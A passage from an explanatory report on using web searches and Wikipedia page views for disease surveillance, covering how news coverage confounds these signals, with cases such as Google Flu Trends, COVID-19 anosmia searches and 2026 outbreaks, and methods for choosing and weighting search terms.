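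The officials had an obvious interest in calming people, and Rospotrebnadzor said the cause of the pneumonia was unknown. But the dispute hardly matters for judging the search data, because even if the officials were wrong, there was only one case of plague behind the surge. About 200 contacts had good reason to look up plague while in isolation, but none of them fell ill, so their searches were background interest too.

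### Ebola in Kenya and hantavirus at sea

Searches for "Ebola" in Kenya rose by more than 5,000% on 11 August 2026, compared with both the previous 24 hours and the same period a week earlier. Omollo (2026), in *Ebola search surge in Kenya*, notes that Kenya had no confirmed case at the time. In the neighbouring region, a DRC outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine, had passed 4,000 confirmed cases. The leading related searches in Kenya were "Ebola outbreak", "what is Ebola" and "what causes Ebola", which people following the news are more likely to search for than people with a fever.

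Kenya's government notified the World Health Organization (WHO) of a first, imported Ebola case on 6 October (WHO Regional Office for Africa, *Kenya confirms first imported Bundibugyo virus disease case; WHO supports control efforts*, 2026). *Kenya Ebola Outbreak and Your US Travel Plans* (Diarra, 2026) reports nine cases in a single cluster by 20 October. The August surge cannot have come from these patients, although in hindsight it could look like an eight-week early warning. Ebola symptoms appear within about 21 days of infection, so anyone infected by 11 August would have been ill by the start of September.

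For the third surge, there are view counts and not just percentages. In spring 2026, passengers and crew on the cruise ship *Hondius* caught Andes virus, a hantavirus that can pass between people. *This is where I'll be, so heavenly* (Igordebraga, CAWylie and colleagues, 2026), a traffic report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, lists 1,509,982 views of the English Wikipedia article "Orthohantavirus" in the week of 3 to 9 May. *'Cause this is thriller, thriller night* (Igordebraga, Serendipodous and colleagues, 2026) lists 709,534 for the next week.

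| Place and period in 2026 | Online activity | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 29 September–5 October | Google searches for "plague" up about 2,800% | None confirmed, one suspected |
| Kenya, 11 August | Google searches for "Ebola" up more than 5,000% | None in Kenya, over 4,000 in the DRC |
| English Wikipedia, 3–9 May | 1,509,982 views of "Orthohantavirus" | 8 |
| English Wikipedia, 10–16 May | 709,534 views of "Orthohantavirus" | 9 |

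Views fell by 53% while the cumulative number of hantavirus cases kept rising, reaching 13 by 27 May (WHO, 2026). *Andes virus outbreak linked to expedition cruise ship travel* (2026) confirms that all 13 were among the ship's 121 passengers and 61 crew. If each of those 182 people had opened the article 100 times in the first week of May, they would have produced 18,200 views, or 1.2% of the total.

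The two Google percentages depend heavily on how many people were searching beforehand. A rise of 2,800% means searches reached 29 times their starting level. That is a very large increase for a term hardly anyone used the week before, and it would be impossible for a term as common as "weather".

### Four Ebola cases and a great deal of television

The news fairly clearly came first in these three surges, but nobody has measured how much of the activity it accounts for. In *Mass Media and the Contagion of Fear: The Case of Ebola in America*, Towers, Afzal and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this for an earlier episode. They chose the United States in autumn 2014 because there was almost no disease there to confound the measurement. By the end of October the country had four laboratory-confirmed cases of Ebola, and Americans had searched and tweeted about it millions of times.

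The team took daily American searches and tweets about Ebola over the six weeks to 31 October, along with the daily number of Ebola-related videos from two major television news networks. They then fitted a model borrowed from epidemiology, in which interest in Ebola is the infection and news videos spread it. In simplified notation,

dS/dt = −βVS

dI/dt = βVS − γI

Here S is the number of people who have not yet taken an interest, I is the number currently searching or tweeting, and V is the number of videos that day. The β value measures how readily a video catches people's interest, and γ measures how quickly they get bored.

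This differs from an ordinary regression of searches on news because people get bored and because fewer people remain who have not yet searched. Suppose 10 million people might look up Ebola, and each day's coverage prompts a fifth of those who have not yet searched to do so. The first day produces 2 million new searchers, the second 1.6 million and the third 1.28 million, although the coverage has not changed. An analyst who assumed a fixed number of searches per news item would wrongly attribute the decline to something else, perhaps a change in the number of patients.

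Towers and colleagues found that each news video prompted tens of thousands of searches and tweets, and that the model accounted for 65% to 76% of the variance in the different series. Even if each of the four patients had prompted 1,000 searches, an implausibly high number, they would have added only 4,000, fewer than a single video did.

The remaining 24% to 35% includes the effects of newspapers, radio, gossip, weekly patterns and chance, so it is not a measure of illness. Television did not necessarily cause the other 65% to 76%, because viewers and newsrooms were reacting to the same announcements. BuzzFeed News' *when and where ebola interest peaked around the world* showed that American search interest reached its highest level in three months when two nurses in Texas caught the virus from a patient. Some people would have heard about the nurses without seeing any of the videos that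 the team counted. Whether television prompted the searches matters little for surveillance, because they came from people who did not have Ebola.

In *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak*, Öztürk and Aylı (2026) compared global Google searches across six outbreaks. They used a scale on which the all-time peak for Ebola searches, in October 2014, is 100.

| Outbreak | Cases | Highest search figure |
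|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014–16 | Over 28,600 | 100 |
| DRC, 2018–20 | 3,481 | 5 |
| DRC and Uganda, 2026 (to July) | Over 3,300 | 6 |

The West African epidemic had about eight times as many cases as the 2018–20 outbreak but a search peak 20 times higher. The difference may reflect the epidemic's spread to the United States and Europe, but the evidence is weak because the table compares a single search peak with a case total built up over years, and Google rounds its figures. Transmission in West Africa was also intense in October 2014, which may explain part of the peak. *Assessing Ebola-related web search behaviour*, by Alicino, Bragazzi and colleagues, examined searches worldwide and in the countries with cases. Öztürk and Aylı summarise the result as a strong global correlation between searches and new cases, distorted by media coverage and by poor internet access where the patients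 were. A strong global correlation can therefore come mostly from searches made far from the outbreak.

### What went wrong with Google Flu Trends

Influenza has millions of patients, so news ought to matter much less. Google Flu Trends, the best-known test of that expectation, did well at first. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) compared each of 50 million common queries with official American flu figures and built a model on the best 45. On data not used for fitting, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures across nine regions. They also warned that an unusual event, such as the recall of a popular cold remedy, could cause a false alarm.

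In its first large failure, Google Flu Trends instead underestimated influenza in spring 2009, even though the new pandemic virus was one of the biggest news stories in the world. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the original model had missed the first wave completely. The model relied on searches for winter complaints such as bronchitis, and heavy news coverage inflates an estimate only if the model includes the terms that worried readers search for.

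For one week in the winter of 2012–13, Google estimated that 10.56% of American clinic visits were for flu-like illness, while the official figure was 4.52%. In *Google Disease Trends: An Update* (2013), Google's own analysts, Copeland, Romano and colleagues, attributed the error to the news. The season was fairly severe, journalists covered its severity heavily, and for an extended period people searched for terms that the model counted as evidence of flu. Google responded by dampening sudden spikes in queries and refitting the model with a different statistical method.

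In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that explanation insufficient because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and a panic in one winter could not explain errors over two years. They thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began returning possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have increased flu-related searches even if no more people were sick.

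The two explanations could both be true. A change to the search engine would raise estimates all year, which fits the long run of errors, and a burst of news coverage would raise them further in January. Outsiders could not tell how much each contributed because Google never published the full list of queries. Lazer and colleagues also complained about this.

The revised model's estimates were still too high in 2013–14. Google replaced it in autumn 2014 with a model that also used recent official figures. In August 2015, Google stopped publishing estimates and passed its search data to research groups at Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC.

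### When coverage does less damage

A model based on Wikipedia page views stayed accurate during the same two periods of heavy coverage, the 2009 pandemic and the 2012–13 flu season. McIver and Brownstein (2014), in *Wikipedia Usage Estimates Prevalence of Influenza-Like Illness*, used views of a few dozen articles, including Wikipedia's main page as a measure of general traffic. Over 294 weeks, their estimates differed from the official figures by an average of 0.27 percentage points. The model identified the correct peak week 17% more often than Google Flu Trends did.

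This is evidence that news need not ruin an influenza model, though the comparison unfairly favors Wikipedia. McIver and Brownstein fitted their model to a period that already contained the pandemic and the severe winter, so its weights could reflect how readers behaved in both, while Google had to estimate January 2013 as it happened. The average also covers many quiet summer weeks in which any reasonable model would be nearly right. Still, a regression on several articles can partly correct for publicity in a way that a single total cannot. It can give a negative weight to an article that mainly news readers open, which offsets some of the views they add to the other articles.

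Dukic, David and Lauderdale (2011) found something similar for MRSA, a bacterial infection that resists common antibiotics and often spreads in hospitals. Their paper, *Internet Queries and Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus Surveillance*, compared American searches with both hospital admissions and news coverage. Searches were a useful predictor of admissions, and news coverage added little. MRSA puts many people in hospital, many of them for long enough that they and their families can read about it.

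Searches can fail to track a disease even when it gets little media coverage. *Is Google Trends a reliable tool for digital epidemiology?* (Cervellin, Comelli and Lippi, 2017) compared two groups of conditions in Italy. Renal colic, nosebleeds and mushroom poisoning had little coverage, while meningitis, Legionella pneumonia and Ebola had a great deal. Searches did not match the official data for either group. The term "mushroom" did follow the season for poisonings almost exactly, but probably because people were looking up how to pick and cook mushrooms.

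So an absence of news removes one source of noise but adds no signal. News coverage distorts the count least when patients generate a large part of it, when the amount of coverage stays fairly steady, and when most people already know what the disease is. A parent who has had flu a dozen times has little reason to look it up because of a headline, whereas few people reading about the *Hondius* in May 2026 had heard of a hantavirus. Even flu searches can follow the news in a year when journalists describe flu as unusually dangerous.

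### Plotting cases, searches and articles together

Before fitting a model, an analyst can learn a lot by plotting cases, online activity and the number of news articles on the same time axis. If online activity peaks with news articles in weeks when cases are flat, as in Russia in October 2026, it is mostly measuring publicity. Cases should be plotted by the date symptoms began, if that is known. The official report date is often the date journalists heard about the case, so using it makes the case series partly follow the news.

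Article counts need as much checking as search data. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) counted English-language headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh and found 32 in March, 160 in April, 172 in May and 32 in June. Part of the fall in June is an artefact, because the web archive that supplied the headlines keeps adding recent pages for months. In Russia, pro-government outlets deleted their reports of plague almost immediately, according to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026). A count of those websites' articles a week later would have missed some of the stories that sent people to Google. It is safer to save daily counts from a fixed list of outlets, then remove the weekly cycle from them as from the search data.

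The number of articles is only a proxy for attention, since one item on the evening news may reach more people than fifty on local websites. Audience figures or minutes of airtime are also worth plotting where available.

### Which series moves first

Activity driven by patients and their families should rise when people fall ill, before the case becomes news, while activity driven by the news should not rise until the first report. In the *Hondius* cluster, the first seven patients fell ill between 6 and 28 April, and WHO heard of the cluster on 2 May, according to WHO's *Hantavirus cluster linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-country* (2026). Views of "Orthohantavirus" reached 1.5 million in the week starting 3 May.

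The April weeks are the most useful because there were cases but no news coverage. Any views above the usual level in those weeks could have come from patients or the people around them. At 50 views per case, seven patients would have added 350 views over more than three weeks. Even that estimate is optimistic, because British and Dutch authorities first reported the cluster as a respiratory illness of unknown cause, so passengers may not have known to look up hantavirus.

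For longer series, analysts usually shift one series in time against the other to find the delay that gives the strongest correlation. *Infodemiology of West Nile Virus in Greece, 2024–2025* (Papadakis, Koufakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for a mosquito-borne disease with 157 severe cases in Greece in 2024 and 76 in 2025. The correlation between cases and views of the Greek Wikipedia article was strongest when views came a week after cases, at 0.80 in 2024 and 0.76 in 2025. For Google searches at the same delay, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45.

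Those figures look encouraging until one allows for the season. West Nile virus has no cases in winter and nobody reads about it then, so a full year of data contains months of matching near-zeros. When the team kept only the transmission season, the Wikipedia correlation for 2025 and both Google correlations lost statistical significance. They also compared week-to-week changes,

Δxₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

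which removes a slow rise and fall common to both series and leaves the question of whether a jump in one precedes a jump in the other. On this test none of the online series led the cases.

A one-week delay could reflect reading by either news readers or patients' families. The Greek cases were dated by symptom onset, and a family might well read about the virus a week later, after a hospital diagnosed the infection. Newspapers would probably report the case at about the same time. Daily data can sometimes separate the two groups, since a news-driven rise tends to be abrupt and to start on the day of a prominent story, as the rises in searches did early in outbreaks in the DRC and Yemen. Weekly totals would not show the order of events in Shelekhov, because the hospital closure, the first reports and the surge all fall in the same week.

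### Regressing searches on cases and news

With enough weeks of data, an analyst can estimate both influences at once:

searchesₜ = β₀ + β₁ × casesₜ + β₂ × articlesₜ + error

β₁ is the number of extra searches per case when coverage stays the same, and β₂ is the number per article when cases stay the same. Fitting the model with cases alone, with articles alone and with both shows how much each adds to the other. Suppose the three r² values are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.82. Cases alone account for 0.60 of the variation in searches, but they add only 0.02 to what articles account for, while articles add 0.22 to what cases account for. The other 0.58 is common to both, and no calculation on these data can assign it to one or the other.

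The equation should normally also include articles from the previous few days, because people keep searching after a story breaks and then lose interest. This adds coefficients to the model. A ten-week outbreak provides too little data to estimate many of them, and with four or five the model could fit almost any pattern.

How well the regression separates the two influences depends on the correlation r between cases and articles. The uncertainty in β₁ grows by a factor of

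1 / √(1 − r²)

compared with what it would be if they were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.5 the factor is 1.15, which hardly matters. At 0.9 it is 2.3, and at 0.99 it is 7.1. An estimate of 50 searches per case, give or take 20, would become 50 give or take 142, which is compatible with patients making no searches at all.

### Comparing places with and without cases

National news also reaches regions that have no patients, so searches there show the effect of the coverage alone. Suppose searches rise from 100 to 180 in a region with an outbreak, and from 100 to 160 in a similar region without one. In the outbreak region, the news probably caused 60 of the 80 extra searches, and cases could have caused at most the other 20.

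The 20 may still be too high, because local papers cover an outbreak more heavily than national ones and healthy people who live near it have more reason to worry. Residents of Irkutsk could see the closed hospitals that people in Moscow only read about. A better comparison region has no cases but is close enough that its residents feel threatened. If coverage declines with distance from the outbreak, an analyst can also plot searches against that distance and look for a jump at the boundary of the affected area. This requires regional counts above the platform's privacy threshold, which is often the hardest condition to meet for a rare disease.

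A country without confirmed cases can also serve as a comparison. Searches in Kenya rose by more than 5,000% in August 2026, though it had no confirmed cases. A rise of the same size in Uganda, where the outbreak had already spread, would therefore be poor evidence that patients there were searching.

### When cases and news rise together

Health officials announce new cases and journalists report the announcements, so in many outbreaks the two series are nearly copies of each other. Suppose that in every week of an outbreak there are exactly ten articles per case, and 50 extra searches per case. Perhaps each case prompts 50 searches and the articles prompt none. Perhaps each article prompts five and the patients none. Any mixture that satisfies

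β₁ + 10β₂ = 50

fits the past equally well. The table compares what three such mixtures predict for later weeks.

| Explanation of the past outbreak | Searches per case | Searches per article | 20 cases, 200 articles | 20 cases, no articles | No cases, 200 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from illness | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Half and half | 25 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| All from news | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

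The three explanations lead to the same predictions as long as news coverage keeps its old relationship to cases, but searches are of little use then because newspapers are already reporting the cases. The predictions differ completely for an outbreak that nobody has reported yet, which is the kind an early-warning system is meant to detect.

The analyst needs weeks with a different ratio of articles to cases, not just more weeks of the same outbreak. The ratio might change because an election pushed the outbreak off the front pages or because a famous person caught the disease. False alarms are useful for the same reason. Russia had heavy coverage and at most one case in October 2026, so the analyst can estimate β₂ almost directly by dividing the extra searches by the number of articles. Applying that value to a later outbreak assumes that one article still prompts as many searches as it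 did during Irkutsk's week of quarantines. Interest in hantavirus halved within a week, which suggests that this assumption may not hold for long. Choosing search terms by cluster can also help to separate patients' searches from those of news readers.

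## Choosing terms that follow illness and not curiosity

Patients and news readers often search for different words. Someone who has just seen a report about plague will type "plague", while a person who has caught it may not know what is causing their fever and painful swelling, and may search for those symptoms instead. Choosing terms that patients use more than other people do can therefore remove some background interest before the analyst fits any model.

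### Disease names, symptoms and treatments

The name of the disease is often the worst term to choose. It appears in headlines and school assignments, and a patient may learn it only at diagnosis, when the case is about to enter the official count anyway. The 2021 preprint of *Learning from pandemics* shows that news coverage of the 2009 influenza pandemic peaked in the last week of April, but infections peaked in October and November, when American searches for "flu" had already dropped well below their spring level.

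A disease name can work better as a search term when the disease is widespread. Lampos and colleagues compared searches with confirmed COVID-19 cases in four English-speaking countries up to May 2020, and "covid" had the highest correlation of any query, at 0.72. Some of this is probably timing, because almost everything connected with the pandemic rose in March. Even searches about staying at home, which is not a symptom, had a correlation of 0.61.

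Unusual symptoms did better than common ones in the same comparison. The correlation was 0.63 for rash, 0.58 for pink eye and 0.49 for loss of smell, while cough, fever and fatigue were not among the leading queries. Coughs have many causes, so a lot of searches for them are unrelated to COVID-19.

Loss of smell stopped looking like an ideal search term for tracking COVID-19 once the public heard about the symptom. On 16 March 2020 a German newspaper published an interview in which the virologist Hendrik Streeck described loss of smell and taste as symptoms of COVID-19, and media around the world repeated the claim. *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues, 2020) covers searches in 17 countries. In 15 of them, searches for "anosmia", the medical name for loss of smell, began to rise that week or the next, although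 the countries were at very different stages of their epidemics.

The weeks before the interview show how closely searches for the two symptoms tracked new cases without publicity. The correlation was 0.80 in Italy, which had 411 confirmed cases per million people by 15 March, and −0.08 in the United States, which had 11 per million. The number of cases does not fully explain the difference between countries, since the correlation was 0.74 in the United Kingdom, with 21 cases per million, and about zero in Germany, with 58.

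Even where searches for smell loss tracked COVID-19 cases, they did so only briefly. Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, compared regions within Italy and the United States. Smell-loss searches correlated with new cases at 0.97 across Italian regions in one week of March, and at 0.74 across American states in the first week of April. In the other weeks they examined, the correlations were low or too uncertain to use. The searches then did not track the second American surge, which began in mid-June. Patients may have had less reason to look up the symptom by then, because most people already knew what it meant.

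Treatment terms have the same problem if journalists use them. In the 2021 preprint, searches for the influenza drug oseltamivir followed the news, while searches for "flu treatment" followed cases. A possible reason given in the preprint is that news reports name the drug and sick people may not remember it. This explanation is plausible, but few analysts would have guessed it beforehand.

A query that seems to come from patients can also fail to track illness. In their 2019 influenza study, Priedhorsky and colleagues fitted simple models to five searches about contagion, including "how long are you contagious", which someone with flu might well search. The models fitted three seasons well but severely overestimated the peaks of the next two.

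### Symptoms that belong to more than one disease

Tracking searches for a symptom instead of a disease name excludes some curious readers but adds patients with other illnesses. Suppose 40 people have a rare disease, 10,000 have influenza, and a quarter of each group searches for "fever". The rare disease contributes 10 searches and influenza contributes 2,500. If influenza cases rise by 1%, they add 25 searches, more than the rare disease contributes in total.

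COVID-19 created this ambiguity for influenza. Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, used four years of searches to predict a normal fifth year, starting on 21 January 2020. Searches for influenza rose above the predicted range in six of the first 13 weeks and in none after that. Searches for four symptoms that the two illnesses share (cough, fever, sore throat and difficulty breathing) were outside their predicted range in the same six weeks.

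| Correlation of US influenza searches with | Year before COVID-19 | First year of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures for flu-like illness | 0.902 | 0.643 |
| Media coverage of influenza | 0.707 | 0.746 |

Searches became less closely correlated with illness, but their correlation with the news held. Masks and distancing later reduced influenza itself, which may explain part of the weaker correlation with illness. But Cai and Sousa-Pinto saw no such fall in the official influenza figures during the first 13 weeks, when searches were furthest from the prediction.

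The official figures can also mix different diseases. They count people with symptoms such as fever and cough and no other known cause, so an untested COVID-19 patient could count as a case of flu-like illness. A model trained on these figures might correctly estimate how many people have a cough and fever without showing which virus they have. That may be enough for a hospital planning its staffing, but not for an analyst looking for a new disease.

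### What deceptiveness measures

To compare terms, an analyst needs to know how much of each count comes from illness. Priedhorsky and colleagues define a feature's deceptiveness in a given week as

g = (|δ| + |ε|) / (|u| + |δ| + |ε|)

where u is case-driven activity, δ is systematic noise and ε is random noise. The bars mean that a negative value counts as positive, so noise that lowers the count is still noise. A value of 0 means the count is all signal, and 1 means it is all noise.

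In the hypothetical quiet week described at the start, the article on the rare disease had 40 views driven by cases, 1,000 background views and 12 from random variation. Its deceptiveness, the share of views not driven by cases, is 1,012 / 1,052, or 0.96. The table compares the article with other hypothetical series, including a symptom search that keeps only a quarter of the signal.

| Series and week | u | δ | ε | g |
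|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease article, quiet week | 40 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.96 |
| Rare disease article, heavy news | 40 | 3,000 | 12 | 0.99 |
| Specific symptom search, quiet week | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Common disease article, quiet week | 4,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Common disease article, heavy news | 4,000 | 3,000 | 12 | 0.43 |

Priedhorsky and colleagues summarise a series by its worst week, so the article on the common disease would score 0.43 over these two weeks. This is sensible because one week of heavy news can ruin an estimate that was accurate all year. But the measure is harsh on a steady background, because 1,000 views that recur every week raise g as much as 1,000 views that come and go, even though a regression can subtract the recurring ones.

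Nobody can calculate g for a real series, because the platform reports only total views. A total of 1,052 could be 40 views from patients and 1,012 from other people, or 400 and 652. Even perfect case counts would not reveal the split, because they show how many people were ill, not why each reader opened the page. Analysts therefore have to estimate deceptiveness from something else, such as how closely a search topic relates to the disease.

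### Shrinking the weights of suspect terms

Priedhorsky and colleagues (2019) tested whether such estimates make an influenza nowcast more accurate, using five American seasons from 2011–12 to 2015–16. They trained models on up to three seasons and tested them on the last two without refitting.

Part of the test used 500 synthetic features, or invented search series. The team made each one by mixing the official flu curve with random noise and patterns such as bursts of media interest, slow drift and annual cycles. Some of these patterns changed only after the training seasons, so no check against past data could have exposed them. Because the team built the series, they knew how misleading each one was.

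For real Google searches they needed a proxy, and they took it from Wikipedia. They started with the article "Influenza" and the 572 articles it linked to, and turned the titles into searches. Some had little to do with flu, such as "George W. Bush", who was president shortly before the 2009 pandemic. Wikipedia sorts its articles into categories, which belong to broader categories. The team counted how many levels they had to climb before an article shared a category with "Influenza". This distance, d, was 1 for "Influenza" itself, 2 for "Infection" and at most 7. They converted it to an estimate of deceptiveness:

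estimated g = 0.05 + 0.9 × (d − 1) / 6

The estimate runs from 0.05 for the closest articles to 0.95 for the most distant.

The team then used these estimates in a regression. Ridge regression fits past cases but penalises large weights, which makes it less likely to fit noise. The version in the study, generalised ridge regression, sets a separate penalty for each search term and minimises

Σₜ(yₜ − β₀ − Σᵢβᵢxᵢₜ)² + λΣᵢκᵢβᵢ²

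The first part is the total squared error over all weeks t. In the second part, βᵢ is the weight of search term i, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and κᵢ increases the penalty for more deceptive terms. Plain ridge regression has κᵢ = 1 for every term. The team tried setting κᵢ to g, g² and g⁴, and also tried a simple cutoff.

Suppose two searches have identical histories, but the first has an estimated g of 0.05 and the second 0.95. Plain ridge regression gives them equal weight because their past data are the same. With κ = g, the first gets 95% of the combined weight and the second 5%. If the second search later jumps for a reason unrelated to illness, the estimate moves only about a tenth as much as it would under plain ridge regression. With κ = g², the second search gets less than 0.3% of the weight.

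In the fifth season, models given accurate or nearly accurate values of the available deceptiveness estimates had a median error of 0.35 percentage points of clinic visits, compared with 0.46 for plain ridge regression. The team also deliberately corrupted the estimates by mixing in values from other terms. With heavily corrupted estimates, the median error was 0.41, but the largest error was 2.7, compared with 0.97 for plain ridge regression. Badly wrong estimates of which terms to trust can therefore lead to larger errors than treating all terms alike.

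Across several measures of accuracy, the new models did a median of 2.1 times as well as plain ridge regression on synthetic features, but only 1.06 times as well on real search topics. Some topic models got worse. The team suggest the gain on real topics was small because all the real searches came from articles linked to "Influenza", so few were very deceptive to begin with, and because category distance is only a rough guide to deceptiveness. It would probably have missed the searches about contagion, for example, because their subject is close to influenza.

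The method at least needs little manual work. Search phrases generated automatically from article titles did about as well as topics matched by hand, so another group could start from the article on a different disease or in another language. *A general method for estimating the prevalence of influenza-like-symptoms with Wikipedia data* (De Toni, Consonni and Montresor, 2021) selects articles by their links instead of their categories. One of its methods favours articles on loops of links that lead out from "Influenza" and back again. This keeps out popular pages that many articles link to but that have little to do with flu. The paper uses this method to estimate influenza in four European countries, although many of its tests trained the models on seasons after the one being estimated as well as before it.

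Better terms also have a limited effect on forecasts. *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts* (Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky, 2019) found that online data improved short-term forecasts most and added relatively little to predictions of when a season would peak and how high.

### Using a pandemic to sort the terms

Wikipedia's categories show what a term is about. Another approach is to choose terms by when people searched for them, regardless of meaning. The 2009 pandemic suits this approach because case counts and news coverage diverged in many weeks.

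Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues published the final version of *Learning from pandemics* in October 2026. They collected American search data for 42 terms related to influenza and 68 related to COVID-19, covering symptoms, treatments, personal care and institutions. Their method for influenza had four steps:

1. They took weekly searches for each term from March 2009 to August 2010 and put them on a common scale.
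2. They measured how far each pair of series differed, week by week, and repeatedly merged the most similar ones into groups. This is called hierarchical clustering, and it gave three groups.
3. They compared the groups with confirmed cases and with mentions of flu on television and in The New York Times. One group of nine terms followed cases most closely, and another followed the news.
4. They used the nine terms to estimate ordinary seasonal influenza from 2010 to 2019, training on earlier seasons and testing on later ones in six different splits.

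The nine selected terms gave better estimates than all 42 in four of the six tests. The two sets tied in one, and in the last test a linear regression on all the terms did better. To check whether the benefit came only from having fewer terms, the team drew 1,000 random sets of nine terms for each test. The random sets had an average r² between 0.56 and 0.81, while the selected terms had values between 0.90 and 0.97. In the last test, however, the selected terms beat only about 60% of the random sets.

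This is better evidence than a good fit to past data, because the team chose the terms during the pandemic and tested them in later years. Other ways of choosing terms also worked. LASSO, a standard method that removes terms by shrinking their weights to zero, performed about as well as clustering, and picking the terms most correlated with cases sometimes did better. But both methods chose different terms from one period to the next, and at one extreme the correlation method kept only "influenza a". Mesquita and colleagues prefer clustering because its list stays the same and people can inspect it.

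An expert would not necessarily have written this list. "Flu symptoms" and "flu prevention" were in the group that followed cases, while "flu precautions" was in the group that followed the news. Terms for general symptoms, such as fever and sore throat, were in the third group. They correlated somewhat with cases but were of limited use without more specific terms.

For COVID-19, the selected terms again did better than the full list, but the gain was modest. The team tested 142 overlapping periods, and accuracy depended heavily on when each one began. In some, r² was above 0.6, and in others it was close to zero or negative. The test was also easier than the one for influenza, because the team had grouped the COVID-19 terms using data from March 2020 to May 2023, which included the weeks they then tried to estimate.

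Selected terms can also stop working. "Loss of smell" became significantly less useful after early 2022, when the Omicron variant had taken over and testing habits had changed, while general queries such as "covid cases" held up better. An analyst following a new variant would need to recheck the list against recent case counts.

### Google's Lyme disease classifier

Google's researchers can see individual searches, so they do not have to pick a few terms in advance. In *Lymelight*, Sadilek, Hswen and colleagues (2020) studied Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that ticks spread. They built a classifier, a program that sorts searches by meaning, which can recognise a misspelling such as "tick bute" or an unusual phrase that an analyst would never list.

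The classifier learned from examples that no person had labelled. A search counted as a positive example if it led someone to spend significant time on a page about Lyme disease, such as the Wikipedia article. Other searches, chosen at random, served as negative examples. The classifier estimated the probability that a query was about Lyme disease from the query's words and the titles, addresses and summaries of its results.

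Sadilek and colleagues counted a person as a possible case only if they had made at least three queries that the classifier had identified as related to Lyme disease. Someone who typed only "Lyme disease" after reading about a celebrity would not qualify, but someone who also searched for "tick rash" and "doxy", short for the antibiotic doxycycline, would be a much stronger candidate. The team counted these people in each American county from June to August, when new infections are most common, and divided each count by the number of active Google users in that county.

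Doctors and other reviewers judged 5,000 queries to test the classifier. Of the queries it marked as about Lyme disease, 81% were, and it found 82% of those the reviewers identified. These figures measure how well it recognizes queries about the disease, not how well it identifies people who have the disease. There is some evidence that many of the people it counted were patients or their relatives, because 26% of them searched for doxycycline within a month, compared with 0.5% of other users.

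The estimates ranked counties in nearly the same order as official figures for 2015, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But Lyme disease is far more common in Connecticut than in Texas every year, and healthy people in Connecticut have more reason to read about ticks. A high correlation across places is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier would detect a sudden outbreak in one of them.

The comparison also covered only 33 of 3,193 counties, because Google withheld results where too few people qualified. The counties with the highest rates, mostly small ones in the Northeast, were among those missing. Coverage was this limited even though the disease had 38,069 reported American cases that year and, by the CDC's estimate, around 300,000 actual cases annually.

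### Choosing terms when cases are few

These methods need more cases than a rare disease usually provides. The regression needs several seasons of cases to fit its weights. Clustering needs an outbreak large enough for patients' searches to affect search volumes, and case counts to identify which group of terms those patients used. With three cases of plague in a week, the group most correlated with cases may be correlated only by chance.

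Wikipedia's categories require no case counts, so an analyst could use them to draw up a list of terms for any disease. But they would be a poor guide to deceptiveness, because category distance can identify articles unrelated to a disease but can't show whether an article's readers have it. The 2019 formula would give the article "Rabies" an estimated deceptiveness of 0.05 in a study of rabies, since the article is exactly on the subject, but its real value in 2013 was above 0.998.

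A classifier becomes less precise as patients make up a smaller share of the people searching. The Lyme test contained 450 relevant queries and 4,550 others, and the published figures imply that the classifier wrongly accepted about 1.9% of the others. Suppose another classifier separated patients' searches from curious ones with the same error rates, and only 100 of 100,000 searches came from patients. It would find 82 of the 100 but also accept about 1,900 of the rest, so only about 4% of the searches it accepted would be from patients. The searches in the Lyme test had all led to pages about the disease, which makes them harder to reject than most everyday searches, but thousands of healthy people also open such pages when a rare disease is in the news.

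An analyst without training data can still choose reasonable terms. One option is to list the phrases a patient or relative might use before diagnosis, including phrases about how they might have caught the disease, and fix the list before comparing it with cases. Another is to borrow terms that worked in a larger outbreak elsewhere, after checking how local people describe the same symptoms. Either list needs reviewing once journalists begin to publicise the symptoms, as they did with loss of smell.

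Choosing better terms does not help when patients make few or no searches. Most of Haiti's cholera patients had no way to look up their symptoms online. If the families of two rabies patients each searched once for the same term and nobody else ever did, the term would have a deceptiveness of zero, but Google Trends would almost certainly report its two searches as zero.

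## Testing whether online data improve on case counts alone

Forecasters can already learn a lot about the present from case counts in the past few weeks. If a country reported 100 cases of a disease two weeks ago and 90 last week, they could guess 80 to 90 for this week without online data. Even carefully chosen search terms are worth adding only if they make such guesses more accurate.

### Setting up a fair comparison

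A fair test puts the analyst in the position of someone working during the outbreak:

1. Fix the search terms, the model and the measure of error before checking how the terms relate to the cases.
2. Pick a week and train the model only on figures that were available by then.
3. Estimate the next period, compare the estimate with the final official count, then move forward a week and repeat.
4. Run a baseline model, which uses only past cases, through the same weeks and compare the errors.

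The simplest baseline repeats the last known count. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) builds a range around that count by randomly drawing past weekly changes, then divides every other model's error by the baseline's. A result of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, and 1.2 means 20% more.

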